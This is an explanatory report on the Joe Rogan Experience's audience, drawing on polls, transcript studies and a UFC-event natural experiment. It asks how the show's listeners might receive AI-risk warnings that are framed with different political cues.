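# How Joe Rogan's audience reads warnings about AI

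## The show, its listeners and the claim to be tested

*The Joe Rogan Experience* is an American interview podcast that Joe Rogan started in December 2009 and still hosts. Rogan is a stand-up comedian and a fight commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts company. His guests come mostly from comedy, fighting, music, science and technology. The conversations are unscripted and last from about one hour to more than five, and by early November 2026 there were more than 2,500 of them. Elon Musk, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump have all been guests, and Rogan endorsed Trump in 2024, but a typical episode is not about politics.

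The show is still the most popular podcast in the United States by some measures but not all. Edison, an audience-research firm, ranked it first by reach among weekly podcast consumers aged 13 and over in the third quarter of 2026, according to Podnews' *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026) (the date in the title is a mistake). *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed* (Stern, 2026) reported that it also came first on Spotify's 2026 lists for the US and the world. On Apple's US chart it fell from first place to third. *Joe Rogan's podcast drops in rankings as he takes aim at Trump* (Backus, 2026) discussed that fall alongside the host's growing criticism of the president, but Apple publishes no listener counts, so outsiders can't tell how big the drop was or what caused it. The show has more than 21 million YouTube subscribers and 18 million Spotify followers, though the two groups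 presumably overlap and not every subscriber listens.

Politics takes up little of the airtime. New York University researchers analyzed the 2024 transcripts of 274 popular podcasts, and they report in Good Authority's *The Joe Rogan of the left, right, and center* that on shows in nonpolitical genres, political content appears in at most about 4 percent of speakers' statements. In a three-hour episode, that would be roughly seven minutes at most, though this is only a rough estimate because statements vary in length.

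Even occasional political remarks on the show may influence listeners. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *The Joe Rogan Effect*, call the show's political messaging "sparse but salient" and argue that repeated exposure to a host builds familiarity and trust, which carry over to those remarks. DeMets (2025), in *Tracing the Anti-Establishment Shift Among Podcasts and the Role of Platforms*, offers a similar psychological explanation. Regular listeners come to feel that the host is a friend (a one-sided bond called a parasocial relationship), and long episodes leave plenty of time to repeat a claim, which makes people more likely to believe it. DeMets concedes that little research has tested what causes people to trust radio and podcasts, so this explanation is plausible but not yet established.

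Rogan is usually described as *heterodox*, meaning that he holds a mix of views that fits neither party's usual platform. Backus reports that in a single episode in November 2026, he praised Trump for closing the border and attacked the use of masked, militarized police on the streets. Rogan has said that he never voted Republican before Trump. He has also said on air that if the country should do one thing for everybody, it is health care, a remark that Good Authority counts as liberal. A moderate sits somewhere between the parties on most questions, whereas Rogan combines a familiar Republican view of the border with a familiar Democratic view of health care. A person's party is normally a decent first guide to what they will think about a new issue such as AI, but it is a worse guide for heterodox people. Rogan's listeners may or may not share his mix of views, since a person can enjoy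 his talk about fighting and still vote only for one party's candidates.

### What an AI warning says

An AI warning is a public claim that AI may cause serious harm. Some of these warnings are about loss of control, the worry that a very capable system will pursue something its makers never intended and that they won't be able to stop it. Developers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing their behavior line by line, and the tests they run afterward can miss things. Other warnings are about misuse, where the system does what its user asks and helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Still others are about power. If a few companies or one government own the machines that do most of the work, they will need everybody else's cooperation much less than employers and rulers have until now.

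People who agree that AI is dangerous often disagree about the remedy. Some want licenses, some want a ban, and some want companies to publish their models so that no single firm controls them. A listener can think that AI may well get out of hand and also think that a federal licensing office would make things worse.

### Political cues

Few people who hear such a warning can check it, because that would mean reading technical reports, knowing which tests are any good, and forming a view about systems that don't exist yet. Even experts who do this work disagree. But a listener can quickly judge who is talking, whom they blame and what they want done.

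These are *political cues*, features of a message, such as its speaker, target or remedy, that listeners use to identify which political side it belongs to. Relying on them can be sensible. If a speaker has been right about things you could check, or has wanted the same things as you, the speaker's word is some evidence about things you can't check. Cues can also help you judge motive. If the person giving the warning would gain money or authority from the proposed solution, it is reasonable to discount the warning a little.

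A listener can learn something about a speaker from a cue without learning whether the speaker's claim is true. Whether engineers can control a given AI system doesn't depend on which party is worried about it. A listener who rejects the danger because they distrust the people describing it has made a mistake, even if the distrust is justified.

It's easy to see cues where there are none, though. A listener who dislikes a call for AI licensing may associate the word "licensing" with the other party, or may have thought about licensing and expect *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that end up serving the large companies they were meant to restrain. Disliking a remedy is just an opinion about policy. A cue is more likely if the remedy changes what the listener believes about the *danger*, but even then the listener may be making a sensible guess about the speaker's motive.

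*Populist framing*, which is talk that sets ordinary people against a corrupt elite, is an especially important set of cues here. The left version usually blames corporations and the very rich, while the right version usually blames government officials, the press, universities and other cultural authorities. Ash and colleagues classify populism and ideology separately in Rogan's transcripts, so a passage can be left-populist, right-populist, or liberal or conservative without being populist. That separation is useful for AI because either side can cast the big AI companies as a corrupt elite, whether as rich corporations or as part of Silicon Valley. A listener can't tell from an attack on them alone whether the speaker is a Sanders voter or a Trump voter.

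### The same warning in two wordings

Two speakers can start from the same factual claim, that companies are building AI systems they can't reliably control and that people could die as a result. One says "a few companies are gambling with your life", while the other says "experts say government must license AI".

| | "A few companies are gambling with your life" | "Experts say government must license AI" |
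|---|---|---|
| Factual claim behind it | Companies are building systems they can't reliably control, and people could die | The same |
| Speaker | Someone who talks to "you" directly | Experts |
| Target | A few companies | No one in particular; AI as a technology |
| Remedy | None given | A government license |

All the differences between the columns are political, or can easily sound political. The gambling version has a culprit, presents the listener as the victim, and includes no demands, so a libertarian and a socialist can both agree with it while disagreeing about what should happen next. The licensing version has no culprit, and accepting it means deferring to experts and giving government a new power. Someone who distrusts both has two reasons to stop listening before considering whether the systems are dangerous.

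Even if Rogan's listeners preferred the gambling version, that wouldn't show that politics was the reason. "Gambling with your life" is also a better line, vivid and personal, while the other sounds like a committee report. And because the speaker, target and remedy all changed at once, nobody could tell which of them caused the preference.

Warnings that mix these elements would help show which ones listeners react to. One example is "a few companies are gambling with your life, and government should make them get a license". If distrustful listeners accept the danger in this version as readily as in the original, then the villain was what mattered and the remedy did little to put them off. If they accept it less readily, the remedy is the problem. Another version could keep the experts and drop the license, as in "experts say a few companies are gambling with your life". A full test would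 vary speaker, target and remedy independently, with two options for each, which makes eight versions of one warning. After each version, researchers would ask one question about how likely the harm is and another about what anybody should do.

### Three claims in one

The idea that Rogan's listeners judge AI warnings partly by their politics is really three claims, and they can fail separately:

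1. Rogan's listeners are unusually distrustful of institutions.
2. They receive anti-elite AI warnings better than warnings that call for regulation.
3. This pattern has something to do with the political shift of 2024, when Rogan endorsed Trump and many young men moved toward the Republicans.

Testing whether Rogan's listeners are unusually distrustful requires comparing them with non-listeners of the same age, sex and education. The audience is mostly male and fairly young, so a survey that compares listeners with all Americans may only measure how young men differ from everyone else. The survey should also measure trust in companies, federal agencies, scientists and the press separately, preferably under presidents of both parties, because distrusting the federal government only when the other party runs it is ordinary partisanship. Lower trust across most of these institutions would support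 the claim. If the gap disappeared in this comparison, or appeared for only one or two institutions, the claim would be wrong or at least badly worded.

Descriptions of the show are weaker evidence. The Survey Center on American Life (2024) wrote of its "openly anti-establishment discourse", but that phrase is about the talk, not the listeners. A Gallup analysis of a 2025 study gives slightly more direct evidence about listeners. According to Semafor, it found that four in ten people who listen to Rogan and other influencers on the right strongly support the right of people with radical views to protest peacefully, against 28% of Republicans overall. So these listeners don't simply mirror the party. However, the question was about protest, not trust, and the figure combines Rogan's listeners with those of other hosts. Listeners to influencers on the left also differed from their own party,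 by 71% to 49%, so the difference may be common to people who follow political talk in general.

The natural test of the claim about wording is an experiment that gives randomly chosen listeners different versions of the same warning. The results would support the claim if listeners rated the danger as more serious after the anti-elite version than after the regulation version, and if this difference were bigger for them than for similar people who don't listen. If nearly all Americans respond better to an attack on a few reckless companies, the finding is about Americans or good slogans rather than Rogan's audience in particular. No difference between the versions would count against the claim, and a stronger response to the regulation version would count against it more heavily. Without an experiment, there is only indirect evidence, such as comments under episodes, which come only from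 people who like to comment, and polls about regulation, which measure opinions of the remedy and often don't show how serious people think the danger is.

The link to 2024 is the hardest of the three to test, partly because the shift didn't all happen in 2024. Ash and colleagues find that Rogan's commentary was often pro-Sanders and left-populist until 2020 and turned pro-Trump and right-populist from 2021. A study that followed the same listeners over several years would provide good evidence for a link if it showed that those who moved toward Trump also became less receptive to warnings that call for regulation. Evidence against a link would be that listeners reacted the same way when Rogan was praising Sanders, or that those who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, react the same way now. In that case the suspicion of elites would be older than the move to the right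 and might not depend on it.

Even a solid link between listening to the show and sharing its host's views would not show which led to the other. An audience can share a host's views through *persuasion*, where the show changed their minds, or through *sorting*, where people who already agreed chose the show. Petrova (2026), in *Listening to Joe Rogan was a stronger predictor of a Trump vote*, reports research in which listening strongly predicted a Trump vote in 2024 even after the researchers accounted for past votes. That makes it less likely that the show merely collects longtime Republicans, but a person already drifting right in 2023 could for that reason have both taken up the podcast and voted for Trump. *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026), which combines two surveys with an analysis of 36,659 podcast episodes, argues that audiences sort themselves more by a taste for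 masculine or feminine content than by ideology. On that account, many men would have come for the fighting and the jokes and met the politics by accident. This leaves more room for persuasion, though a taste for that kind of content could easily go along with a political leaning that surveys don't capture well.

Rogan's more recent quarrels with the Trump administration over tariffs, immigration enforcement and the Iran war allow one more test. If listeners take their political cues from him, their reactions to AI warnings should have become less partisan as he moved away from the president. If their reactions come from a distrust of institutions that predates their listening, his change of mind should have made little difference.

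## Surveys of who listens to Joe Rogan

Published estimates of the share of Rogan's listeners who are Republicans range from about a third to nearly half, and much of the difference probably comes from whom the pollsters count. Some count people who call themselves avid fans, while others count people who listen every week, get news from the show, or like the host. These distinctions matter because a person who likes Rogan but never listens won't hear a warning about AI on the show, and a person who listens for the talk about fighting may skip an episode with an AI researcher.

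### Avid fans and weekly listeners

The higher estimate counts people who call themselves fans. *Few Politicians Have Appeared on Joe Rogan's Podcast* (Morning Consult, March 2022) reports a February 2022 poll that asked 4,420 US adults whether they were avid fans of Rogan, casual fans or not fans at all. About one in ten said they were avid fans, and a little over two in ten said they were casual fans. Among the avid fans, 46% were Republicans and 23% were Democrats, according to UnHerd (2022), which drew on charts that the Morning Consult article's writer had posted on Twitter.

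Morning Consult also reported that 48% of avid fans had not voted for Trump in 2020. Tim Miller, a former Republican campaign spokesman who now writes for an anti-Trump publication, saw this as an opening for Democrats. But the 48% includes fans who didn't vote at all, and there could be many of them in a young audience.

The lower estimate describes weekly listeners. In October 2024, Edison Research's *Who Joe Rogan Listeners are Likely to Support in the Election* (2024) reported that 35% of them were independent or "something else", 32% Republican and 27% Democratic. The post gives no sample size, but Edison interviewed 5,086 weekly podcast consumers aged 13 and over for its ranking of late 2025, according to Barrett Media's *The Joe Rogan Experience Earns Top Spot on Edison Research’s Top 50* (2026), and only some of them would have been Rogan listeners. Edison first released the results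 in an email that mistakenly presented the voting preferences of all weekly podcast listeners as those of Rogan's audience, and later corrected it.

The two estimates may differ because people can listen to the show every week without being avid fans. If Democrats are more likely than Republicans to listen this way, a survey of avid fans will miss many of them. The numbers fit that explanation fairly well. Morning Consult's figures leave 31% of avid fans outside the two parties, close to Edison's 35%, so the estimates differ mainly in the balance between Republicans and Democrats.

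The two and a half years between the surveys are a less likely explanation. Ash and colleagues' transcripts show Rogan moving toward Trump over that period, so if his audience had moved with him, the later survey should have found more Republicans. Differences in method may have contributed, since Edison's podcast research starts at age 13 and teenagers are probably less attached to a party than adults are. Answers to both questions from the same people would have settled this, but neither firm published them.

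The label "independent" can also mislead, because many of the listeners outside the parties evidently leaned toward one of them. In the same Edison data, 54% of weekly listeners leaned toward Trump, so at least 22 percentage points of his support came from people who didn't call themselves Republicans.

Some fans may not listen to the show. *From Punchlines to Politics* (Rasheed, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative survey of 1,600 adults from early 2025, and Petrova reports that nearly 10% of them listened at least occasionally. Morning Consult's survey, three years earlier, had found that about three times that share were fans. The gap may partly reflect the time between the surveys and people's tendency to overstate their habits, but its size suggests that many casual fans know Rogan from UFC broadcasts or short clips. Morning Consult asked about Rogan himself,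 so its figure would have included them.

The surveys agree much more closely on sex and age. Men made up 72% of avid fans, 80% of Edison's weekly listeners and more than 70% of the occasional listeners in the 2025 survey. Edison found that 51% of weekly listeners were aged 18 to 34. UnHerd's figure was 46% for avid fans and 26% for people who weren't fans.

Ash and colleagues provide a check on these answers that doesn't depend on memory, using a panel whose members let a research company record what they played on YouTube and Spotify between January 2023 and October 2025. Men accounted for 83% of the hours spent on Rogan. The median age of his audience was 35, close to Edison's figure, but people aged 19 to 28 accounted for only 17% of the hours. The typical listener is therefore a man in his thirties, not a college student. Panel members aged 19 to 28 who played any Rogan averaged 2.2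 hours each, less than the length of many single episodes. Surveys that count people who tune in "at least occasionally" can therefore include people who listen very little.

Morning Consult found that nearly seven in ten avid fans had no college education, about the same share as among nonfans, and that household incomes differed little between the two groups. A quarter of avid fans were Hispanic, compared with 15% of nonfans.

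### People who get news from the show

Pollsters who ask about news find a much more conservative audience. In March 2025, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 9,482 US adults which of 30 sources they had heard of, trusted and regularly got news from. In *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources*, Shearer, Eddy and colleagues (2025) report that among Republicans and independents who lean Republican, 22% said they regularly got news from Rogan's podcast and 31% that they trusted it as a news source.

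Shearer and colleagues also placed each source's news audience on a scale that combines party with ideology. Rogan's came out to the right of Fox News's. This is compatible with Edison's figure of 27% Democrats because the question leaves out listeners who don't consider the show a source of news. A Democrat who puts on an interview with a comedian or a physicist has no reason to call it news. Since politics takes up so little of the show, people who use it as a news source are using it in an unusual way, and they may be more drawn to its politics than other listeners are.

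Pew later linked these answers to a second survey of the same panel. In November 2025 it sorted 10,357 adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about political values. Pew Research Center's *How voting, political participation and news sources differ across political typology groups* (2026) gives the share of each group that gets news from Rogan. Among all adults, the share is 12%. Multiplying each group's share by its size roughly shows who makes up his news audience. The sizes below come from Pew Research Center (2026), except for that of the No Apologies Right, which comes from the political writer Damon Linker.

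| Pew's group | Share of US adults | Share of the group that gets news from Rogan | Estimated share of his news audience | View of politicians' motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Apologies Right | 9% | 42% | 31% | More skeptical |
| Faith First Conservatives | 12% | 26% | 26% | More skeptical |
| Unconventional Right | 12% | 18% | 18% | Less skeptical |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 11% | 8% | 7% | Less skeptical |
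| Tuned-Out Middle | 9% | 6% | 4% | Less skeptical |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 18% | 4% | 6% | Less skeptical |
| Left-Out Left | 12% | 6% | 6% | More skeptical |
| Loyal Liberals | 11% | 1% | 1% | Less skeptical |
| Leftward Progressives | 7% | 1% | 1% | More skeptical |

On this estimate, well over half of the people who get news from Rogan belong to the No Apologies Right or the Faith First Conservatives, although these two groups contain only about a fifth of American adults. Both groups are engaged and among the most ideologically consistent American voters. The Unconventional Right looks most like Rogan himself. Pew Research Center (2026) describes its members as Republican-oriented and conservative in many areas "but not across the board". They supply less than a fifth of his news audience, and the four groups on the left together supply roughly one in seven, so the audience's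 views are not very mixed even though Rogan's are.

A greater Republican taste for podcasts doesn't explain this tilt. In 2024 the polling company YouGov found that 42% of Democrats had listened to podcasts weekly in the previous month, compared with 35% of Republicans. The tilt also appears among young adults. *Young Americans' favorite podcasts reveal a stark partisan split*, from Axios, reports a February 2025 poll of 972 people aged 18 to 34. In that poll, 27% of Trump voters listened to Rogan at least once a month, compared with 6% of Harris voters. For *The Daily*, a *New York Times* news podcast, the figures were 14% and 13%.

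The gap is wide, but nearly three quarters of those young Trump voters didn't listen to Rogan even once a month. Polls of young Republican men are therefore a poor substitute for polls of his listeners. The comparison also leaves out people who didn't vote, as many people that age usually don't.

### People who like the host

Liking Rogan is the loosest definition of all, since it requires no listening. YouGov's *Favorability of Media Figures* (2026) covered 1,139 adult citizens between February 23 and March 1, 2026. Overall, 38% had a favorable opinion of him, 35% an unfavorable one, and 26% didn't know. The interesting part is in the crosstabs, meaning the results broken down by group:

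| Group | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 63% | 10% |
| Independents | 37% | 32% |
| Democrats | 13% | 68% |
| Men | 48% | 36% |
| Women | 28% | 36% |
| Ages 18–29 | 33% | 42% |
| Ages 45–64 | 43% | 33% |

Rogan's audience is younger than the country as a whole, but adults under 30 were the only age group in which more people disliked him than liked him. Young women who don't listen to him presumably account for much of the difference.

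Comparing these figures with Pew's suggests how loose the definition is, since about three times as many Republicans like Rogan as get news from him. The Survey Center on American Life's *What Trump’s Appearance on Joe Rogan’s Podcast Says About the Gender Divide* (2024) found that 72% of voters who like Rogan also viewed Trump favorably, but that figure applies to this broad group of admirers, not to his listeners.

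The country's overall opinion of him has barely changed. Echelon Insights' *Verified Voter Omnibus Survey* (2022) found favorable opinions ahead of unfavorable ones by 2 points among 1,029 registered voters that January, and the YouGov figures put them ahead by 3. The two firms surveyed slightly different populations, and the total could have stayed stable because Republicans came to like him more while Democrats came to like him less. Still, the 2026 crosstabs leave little doubt that Rogan's name has become a political cue. A Democrat who has never heard an episode may well discount an AI warning because it came from his show.

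### How distrustful they are

*Podcasting the Crisis of Masculinity* (Stecula, Young and colleagues, 2025) most directly supports the claim that Rogan's listeners are unusually distrustful of institutions. The researchers used two national probability samples, one of 2,907 people in October 2022 and one of 1,000 in November 2023. In such samples, people are selected at random instead of volunteering. The researchers compared listeners' backgrounds, political attitudes, cultural values and media habits, and placed the show within the "manosphere", a loose network of online shows and forums about men and masculinity.

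They found that the audience crosses the usual party lines. What its members share is a set of cultural attitudes:

- distrust of institutions
- "epistemic skepticism", roughly a doubt about what recognized authorities present as knowledge
- conspiracism, a readiness to explain events by secret plots
- distinctive views on gender and race

If that is right, both Democrats and Republicans who listen to Rogan might resist an AI warning that relies on experts, and a listener's party would be a poor guide to their reaction.

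If about one adult in ten listens, as in the 2025 survey, the larger sample would have included about 290 listeners and the smaller one, from 2023, about 100. A percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the 2023 sample alone could reveal only large differences.

Both samples date from before Rogan endorsed Trump, so the endorsement can't have created the distrust. But both also date from after his commentary turned right-populist in 2021, while Joe Biden was president, so some of the distrust may have been ordinary Republican dislike of a Democratic government. Nobody can tell from these samples whether Rogan's listeners were equally distrustful when he was praising Sanders.

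Pew counted a narrower group, which partly explains why its news audience is very conservative while the broader audience crosses party lines. But an audience can also lean heavily Republican and still stand out more for its distrust than for its party, if the Republicans who listen are mostly the distrustful ones. Some evidence for this comes from *Many Americans who generally distrust national news organizations still express trust* (Liedke and Shearer, 2025), which found in the March 2025 survey that people who distrusted national news organizations were more likely than others to trust Rogan as a news source. The same was true among Republicans alone, so party can't be the whole explanation.

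Among Pew's nine groups, those on the right follow a similar pattern. In the two conservative groups that are more skeptical of politicians' motives, 42% and 26% get news from Rogan, compared with 18% and 8% in the two less skeptical groups. Skepticism may not explain the difference, because the No Apologies Right are also the most eager to talk politics, and that alone could bring them to political podcasts.

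Skepticism makes almost no difference to whether people on the left get news from Rogan's show. Leftward Progressives are cynical about politicians and Loyal Liberals are not, but 1% of each group gets news from it. Liedke and Shearer likewise found that Democrats who distrust the national news don't favor any particular source much over the others. Distrust seems to go with getting news from Rogan mainly among people who are already on the right. Stecula and colleagues make a broader claim, about his listeners as a whole.

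In *What Podcaster Audiences Want From U.S. Democracy* (June 2026), Miljanich and Lall analyzed a 2025 study of more than 20,000 adults by Gallup and the Kettering Foundation. About 1,000 of those adults named a podcaster or influencer as one of their top news sources. Only Rogan's show and the liberal *MeidasTouch* had enough followers to report separately. Among Rogan's listeners, 37% called voting a very effective way to influence government, 14 points below Republicans overall. Among *MeidasTouch* listeners, 64% did, well above Democrats overall.

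Gallup counts only people who depend on Rogan for news as his listeners, an even stricter test than Pew's. The survey must include well under 1,000 of them. If there were 200, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so a 14-point gap is probably not due to chance. The gap could still reflect differences in age or sex, because Gallup compared these listeners with Republicans as a whole.

Among listeners to Rogan and other hosts on the right, 33% believed that officials are held accountable to the law, compared with 48% of Republicans overall. They answered in 2025, when Trump was president for nearly the whole year, so it is harder to attribute their doubts to the other party being in power. The gap was larger on the left, where 8% of people who follow left-leaning influencers believed this, compared with 26% of Democrats overall. Doubt that officials are held accountable seems to be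 common among people who follow political influencers of any kind.

Miljanich and Lall briefly mention a result that counts against the claim that this audience is generally distrustful. Influencer audiences did not differ substantially from other people with the same political leaning in their trust in election workers or their ratings of key democratic institutions. A generally distrustful audience should have differed on these measures too. The result combines the audiences of all the right-leaning hosts, including Tucker Carlson and Megyn Kelly, so Rogan's listeners might be an exception. But it suggests that their distrust is selective, and that predicting their reaction to an AI warning requires asking about the particular institution in it.

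Newspapers may be one of the institutions Rogan's listeners distrust most, though the most striking figure is British. In an undated profile of the show's listeners in Great Britain, YouGov found that 12% trusted newspapers to tell the truth, compared with 29% of men and 25% of women. The gap therefore isn't just due to the audience being male, but age may explain some of it, because 56% of the listeners were under 35, twice the share in the general public. The British press also differs from the American press. The profile fits Stecula and colleagues' finding about gender, since only 41% of listeners agreed that the sexes aren't treated equally at work, against 65% of men.

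Vaccination is a rare case where a survey recorded what Rogan's fans did as well as what they thought. In February 2022, while Rogan was being criticized for giving vaccine skeptics a sympathetic hearing, Morning Consult found that avid fans were less likely than nonfans to have had a COVID-19 vaccine. Still, 55% of avid fans had been vaccinated, as public health officials asked, though some will have needed the vaccine for a job or a flight.

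### Whether anyone follows the same listeners

None of these surveys tracks the same listeners' opinions over time. Stecula and colleagues drew two separate samples, so any change in listeners' distrust between them could come from persuasion or from a change in who listens.

The recordings that Ash and colleagues used cover nearly three years, but they show what people played, not what they believed. Pew comes closest to following the same listeners over time. It regularly surveys members of the same panel, and its two 2025 surveys were eight months apart, but the published results combine a single measure of people's news sources with a single measure of their values. If Pew asked the same people about Rogan and trust again, it could compare those who had started or stopped getting news from him with those who hadn't.

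## Measuring the rightward shift in transcripts and votes

The claim that Rogan's audience moved right can mean that the conversation on the show changed, that different people started listening, or that the same listeners changed how they vote. These can happen separately. For example, if a host turns right and his left-wing listeners leave, the audience becomes more Republican without any listener changing their mind.

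Researchers know a fair amount about what is said on the show, less about how its listeners vote, and very little about how the makeup of the audience has changed. The Daily Beast's 2025 article *Podcast Bros Turn on Trump as His Popularity Sinks* described the audience of the podcasters who had hosted Trump as increasingly Republican, but that trend could arise because Republicans started listening, other listeners left, or existing listeners became Republican.

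### The endorsement and the 2024 vote

Rogan once called Trump an "existential threat to democracy itself" and turned down several invitations to host him, according to the Survey Center on American Life. Trump came on the show in October 2024, followed by his running mate, JD Vance, and then by Musk, who was helping to pay for the campaign. Rogan endorsed Trump on the eve of the election. *Podcasting as presidential campaign outreach*, a paper from the Australian research institute USSC, concludes that Trump's podcast appearances probably brought out young men who seldom vote.

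How far young men moved in 2024 depends on the survey. USSC reports that they chose Trump over Harris by 49% to 47%. AP VoteCast put Trump's share at 56%, according to *In Shift From 2024, Young Men, White Youth, Non-College Youth* by CIRCLE, a Tufts University center that studies young voters. In that year's House races, men under 30 favored Democrats by 3 points, according to the exit poll that Mesa (2026) used as a baseline in *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*. These numbers could reflect a *realignment*, a lasting move of a group of voters from one party to another, or an evenly split group that liked one candidate.

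Voting records cover a longer period. Ash and colleagues used files from 2000 to 2024 that show which party's primary (the election to choose its candidate) each person voted in. For years, the Republican share of primary voters was about 7.5 points higher among men than women at every age. The gap began to widen in 2018 for people aged 19 to 23 and in 2020 for those aged 24 to 28, and by 2024 it had almost doubled in both groups. It stayed fairly stable among older voters.

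By the same researchers' count, Rogan's show was still mostly left-populist in 2018. Given these dates, something else must have started the shift, even if he added to it later.

### How the talk changed

Ash and colleagues collected transcripts from December 2011 to August 2025 and split them into 466,328 chunks of 256 words, each a minute or two of talk. Each chunk starts halfway through the previous one, so a remark cut off in one chunk usually appears whole in the next. They used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, to label whether each chunk made Sanders or Trump look good or bad. They also used it to label each chunk's political slant, with separate labels for populist and non-populist talk on each side.

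About 8.5% of the chunks had a political slant. Right populism accounted for 3.5% of all chunks, left populism for 2.9%, and the other two labels for about 1% each. Another 20% were political but had no clear slant. Politics comes up far more often by this measure than in the New York University estimate of at most 4% of statements, though one political remark may be enough to make a whole chunk count as political.

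Right populism overtook left populism in 2021 and peaked around the 2024 election. Praise for Sanders was most common in 2016 and 2020, and praise for Trump in 2024. None of the nine cable news shows in a similar analysis changed sides like this. Sean Hannity's program on Fox News was also far more political, with right populism in 42% of its chunks.

The show became friendlier to Trump as the 2024 election approached, but over the whole period, transcript chunks that made him look bad outnumbered those that made him look good by almost five to one.

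The labels describe Rogan and his guests together, because the researchers told the model to judge each chunk as a whole and not to attribute statements to particular speakers. The graph could have looked much the same if Rogan's opinions had not changed and he had invited more right-wing guests. The model was also not very accurate. It agreed with the researchers on 52% of the 50 chunks they labeled by hand, compared with roughly 20% expected by chance. Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of thousands of chunks, so they are unlikely to have created the trend.

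A systematic bias wouldn't cancel out, and the instructions to the model may introduce one. They tie left populism to blaming corporations and right populism to blaming experts, for example over COVID rules. A host who complained about drug companies in 2019 and public health officials in 2021 would be relabeled from left to right, even if his basic view, that powerful people lie to everybody else, hadn't changed. The pandemic may therefore explain part of the shift in 2021. The candidate labels don't have this problem and also show a move toward Trump, so the shift isn't just a product of the definitions.

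*From Punchlines to Politics* identifies a second, earlier change. Its researchers used an algorithm to sort the words of 2,175 episodes, from December 2009 to December 2024, into 45 topics. According to Petrova, crude humor and sexual jokes declined steadily, while talk about elections, foreign policy and free speech increased markedly from around 2016. So the show became more political about five years before it turned right, and for much of that time Sanders was the politician favored most on the show.

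The same analysis shows how easily politics gets into other subjects. Personal stories connected most of the themes, and the algorithm grouped vaccines with fitness because the two tended to come up together. A listener could pick up a view of public health officials from a conversation that seemed to be about fitness.

### Policy and blame

Ash and colleagues found right populism at its peak in 2024, but the New York University researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about that year. They had Google's Gemini model score each political statement from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative), then combined the scores into one for each episode. They report in Good Authority that most of Rogan's 2024 episodes came out left of center, although the more conservative ones clustered around the election.

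Part of the disagreement comes from counting episodes instead of chunks. In one episode that the New York University team labeled liberal, Rogan and the comedian Bridget Phetasy agreed, while discussing welfare, that no American should go hungry. A few such remarks can decide the score of a long, mostly nonpolitical episode, which then counts as much as three hours with a conservative activist. In a count of chunks, the activist's episode would count for far more.

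The larger difference is in what the labels mean. The statements that Gemini labeled liberal stressed social equality, government intervention in the economy and progressive social change, while the conservative ones stressed individual responsibility, limited government, traditional values and national security. These are mostly views about what society should do. The populist labels depend mainly on whom the speaker blames. Some invented remarks show how the two can come apart:

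| Remark | Policy leaning | Populist blame |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody should go bankrupt over a hospital bill" | Liberal | None |
| "Billionaires bought both parties and left workers with nothing" | Liberal | Left |
| "Health officials lied to ordinary people to protect their own power" | Conservative, if anything | Right |
| "Health officials lied to ordinary people, and government should pay everyone's medical bills" | Liberal | Probably right |

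Rogan could plausibly make the last remark. A show full of such remarks would count as left-leaning in one study and right-leaning in the other, so both studies could be correct about 2024.

People who distrust officials may still support regulation. Someone who agrees with the last remark distrusts health officials and wants government to do more. That person might reject an AI warning from a federal agency and still support strict rules for AI companies.

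### UFC events as a test of persuasion

Transcripts can't show whether listeners acted on what they heard. Comparing the votes of listeners and non-listeners can't show this either, because people choose what they listen to. To find people drawn to Rogan for reasons unrelated to their politics, Ash and colleagues used UFC events. Rogan is the UFC's most prominent commentator, so an event in a city brings him to the attention of fight fans there, many of them young men.

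The researchers first used their panel's YouTube and Spotify records to check that local events increase interest in Rogan. In the 150 days after a local event, the chance that a young man played something of Rogan's on a given day rose by about half a percentage point relative to other panel members. That is a large increase compared with the panel's average of between 0.5% and 0.8%. Google searches for Rogan also rose in the host area in the quarter of the event.

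The next step was to see how people voted afterward. A simple before-and-after comparison of young men would pick up anything else going on in the city. The UFC might favor booming cities, for example, and a boom might change how everyone there votes. So the researchers looked at whether young men, aged 19 to 28, moved *differently* from young women and from older people of both sexes. The invented figures below, for the share of a county's primary voters who chose the Republican primary, show the arithmetic:

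| | Before the event | After the event | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| Young women | 42% | 44% | +2 |
| **Gap among the young** | **8 points** | **11 points** | **+3** |
| Older men | 58% | 59.5% | +1.5 |
| Older women | 51% | 52% | +1 |
| **Gap among older people** | **7 points** | **7.5 points** | **+0.5** |

Everyone in this county became more Republican, which might be due to the boom. Even among older people, men moved a little more than women, which might be due to something that affects men of all ages. Subtracting that leaves 2.5 points specific to young men. The real calculation also compares these changes with those in other counties in the same state, and it counts events from the two years before the election.

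Across all elections, the researchers found no effect distinguishable from zero. The result changed when they grouped the elections by which candidate Rogan favored. UFC events widened the gap in Republican voting between young men and young women by about 2.5 points in the 2024 presidential primaries, when he favored Trump, and narrowed it by about 1.5 points in 2016 and 2020, when he favored Sanders.

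The reversal matters because the UFC has its own political ties. Trump is close to the company and regularly attends its events, so an event might make young men more Republican even if Rogan had no influence on them. But that effect would push them in the same direction every time, so it can't easily explain why they moved toward the Democrats when Rogan was praising Sanders.

The researchers also looked for effects where there shouldn't be any. Boxing matches and NASCAR races, which draw similar crowds but don't feature Rogan, didn't produce the pattern. Neither did UFC events after the election. There was also no effect in primaries held in the same years without Sanders or Trump on the ballot. This last result suggests that Rogan led young men to support a candidate rather than a party. If so, a man who voted for Trump because of Rogan didn't necessarily adopt other Republican views,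 including on AI.

Something other than Rogan's influence could also have produced the reversal. Trump had no serious opponent for the Republican nomination in 2020, and Biden had none for the Democratic nomination in 2024. If UFC events simply made young men more interested in voting, those men would have voted in whichever primary was contested, the Democratic one in 2020 and the Republican one in 2024, regardless of what Rogan said. Both parties had contested primaries in 2016, so a separate estimate for that year would help distinguish these explanations, but the main results combine it with 2020.

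Rogan's endorsement also can't explain the 2024 result, because he made it months after the primaries had ended. At most, young men were responding to the friendlier talk about Trump that came before the endorsement.

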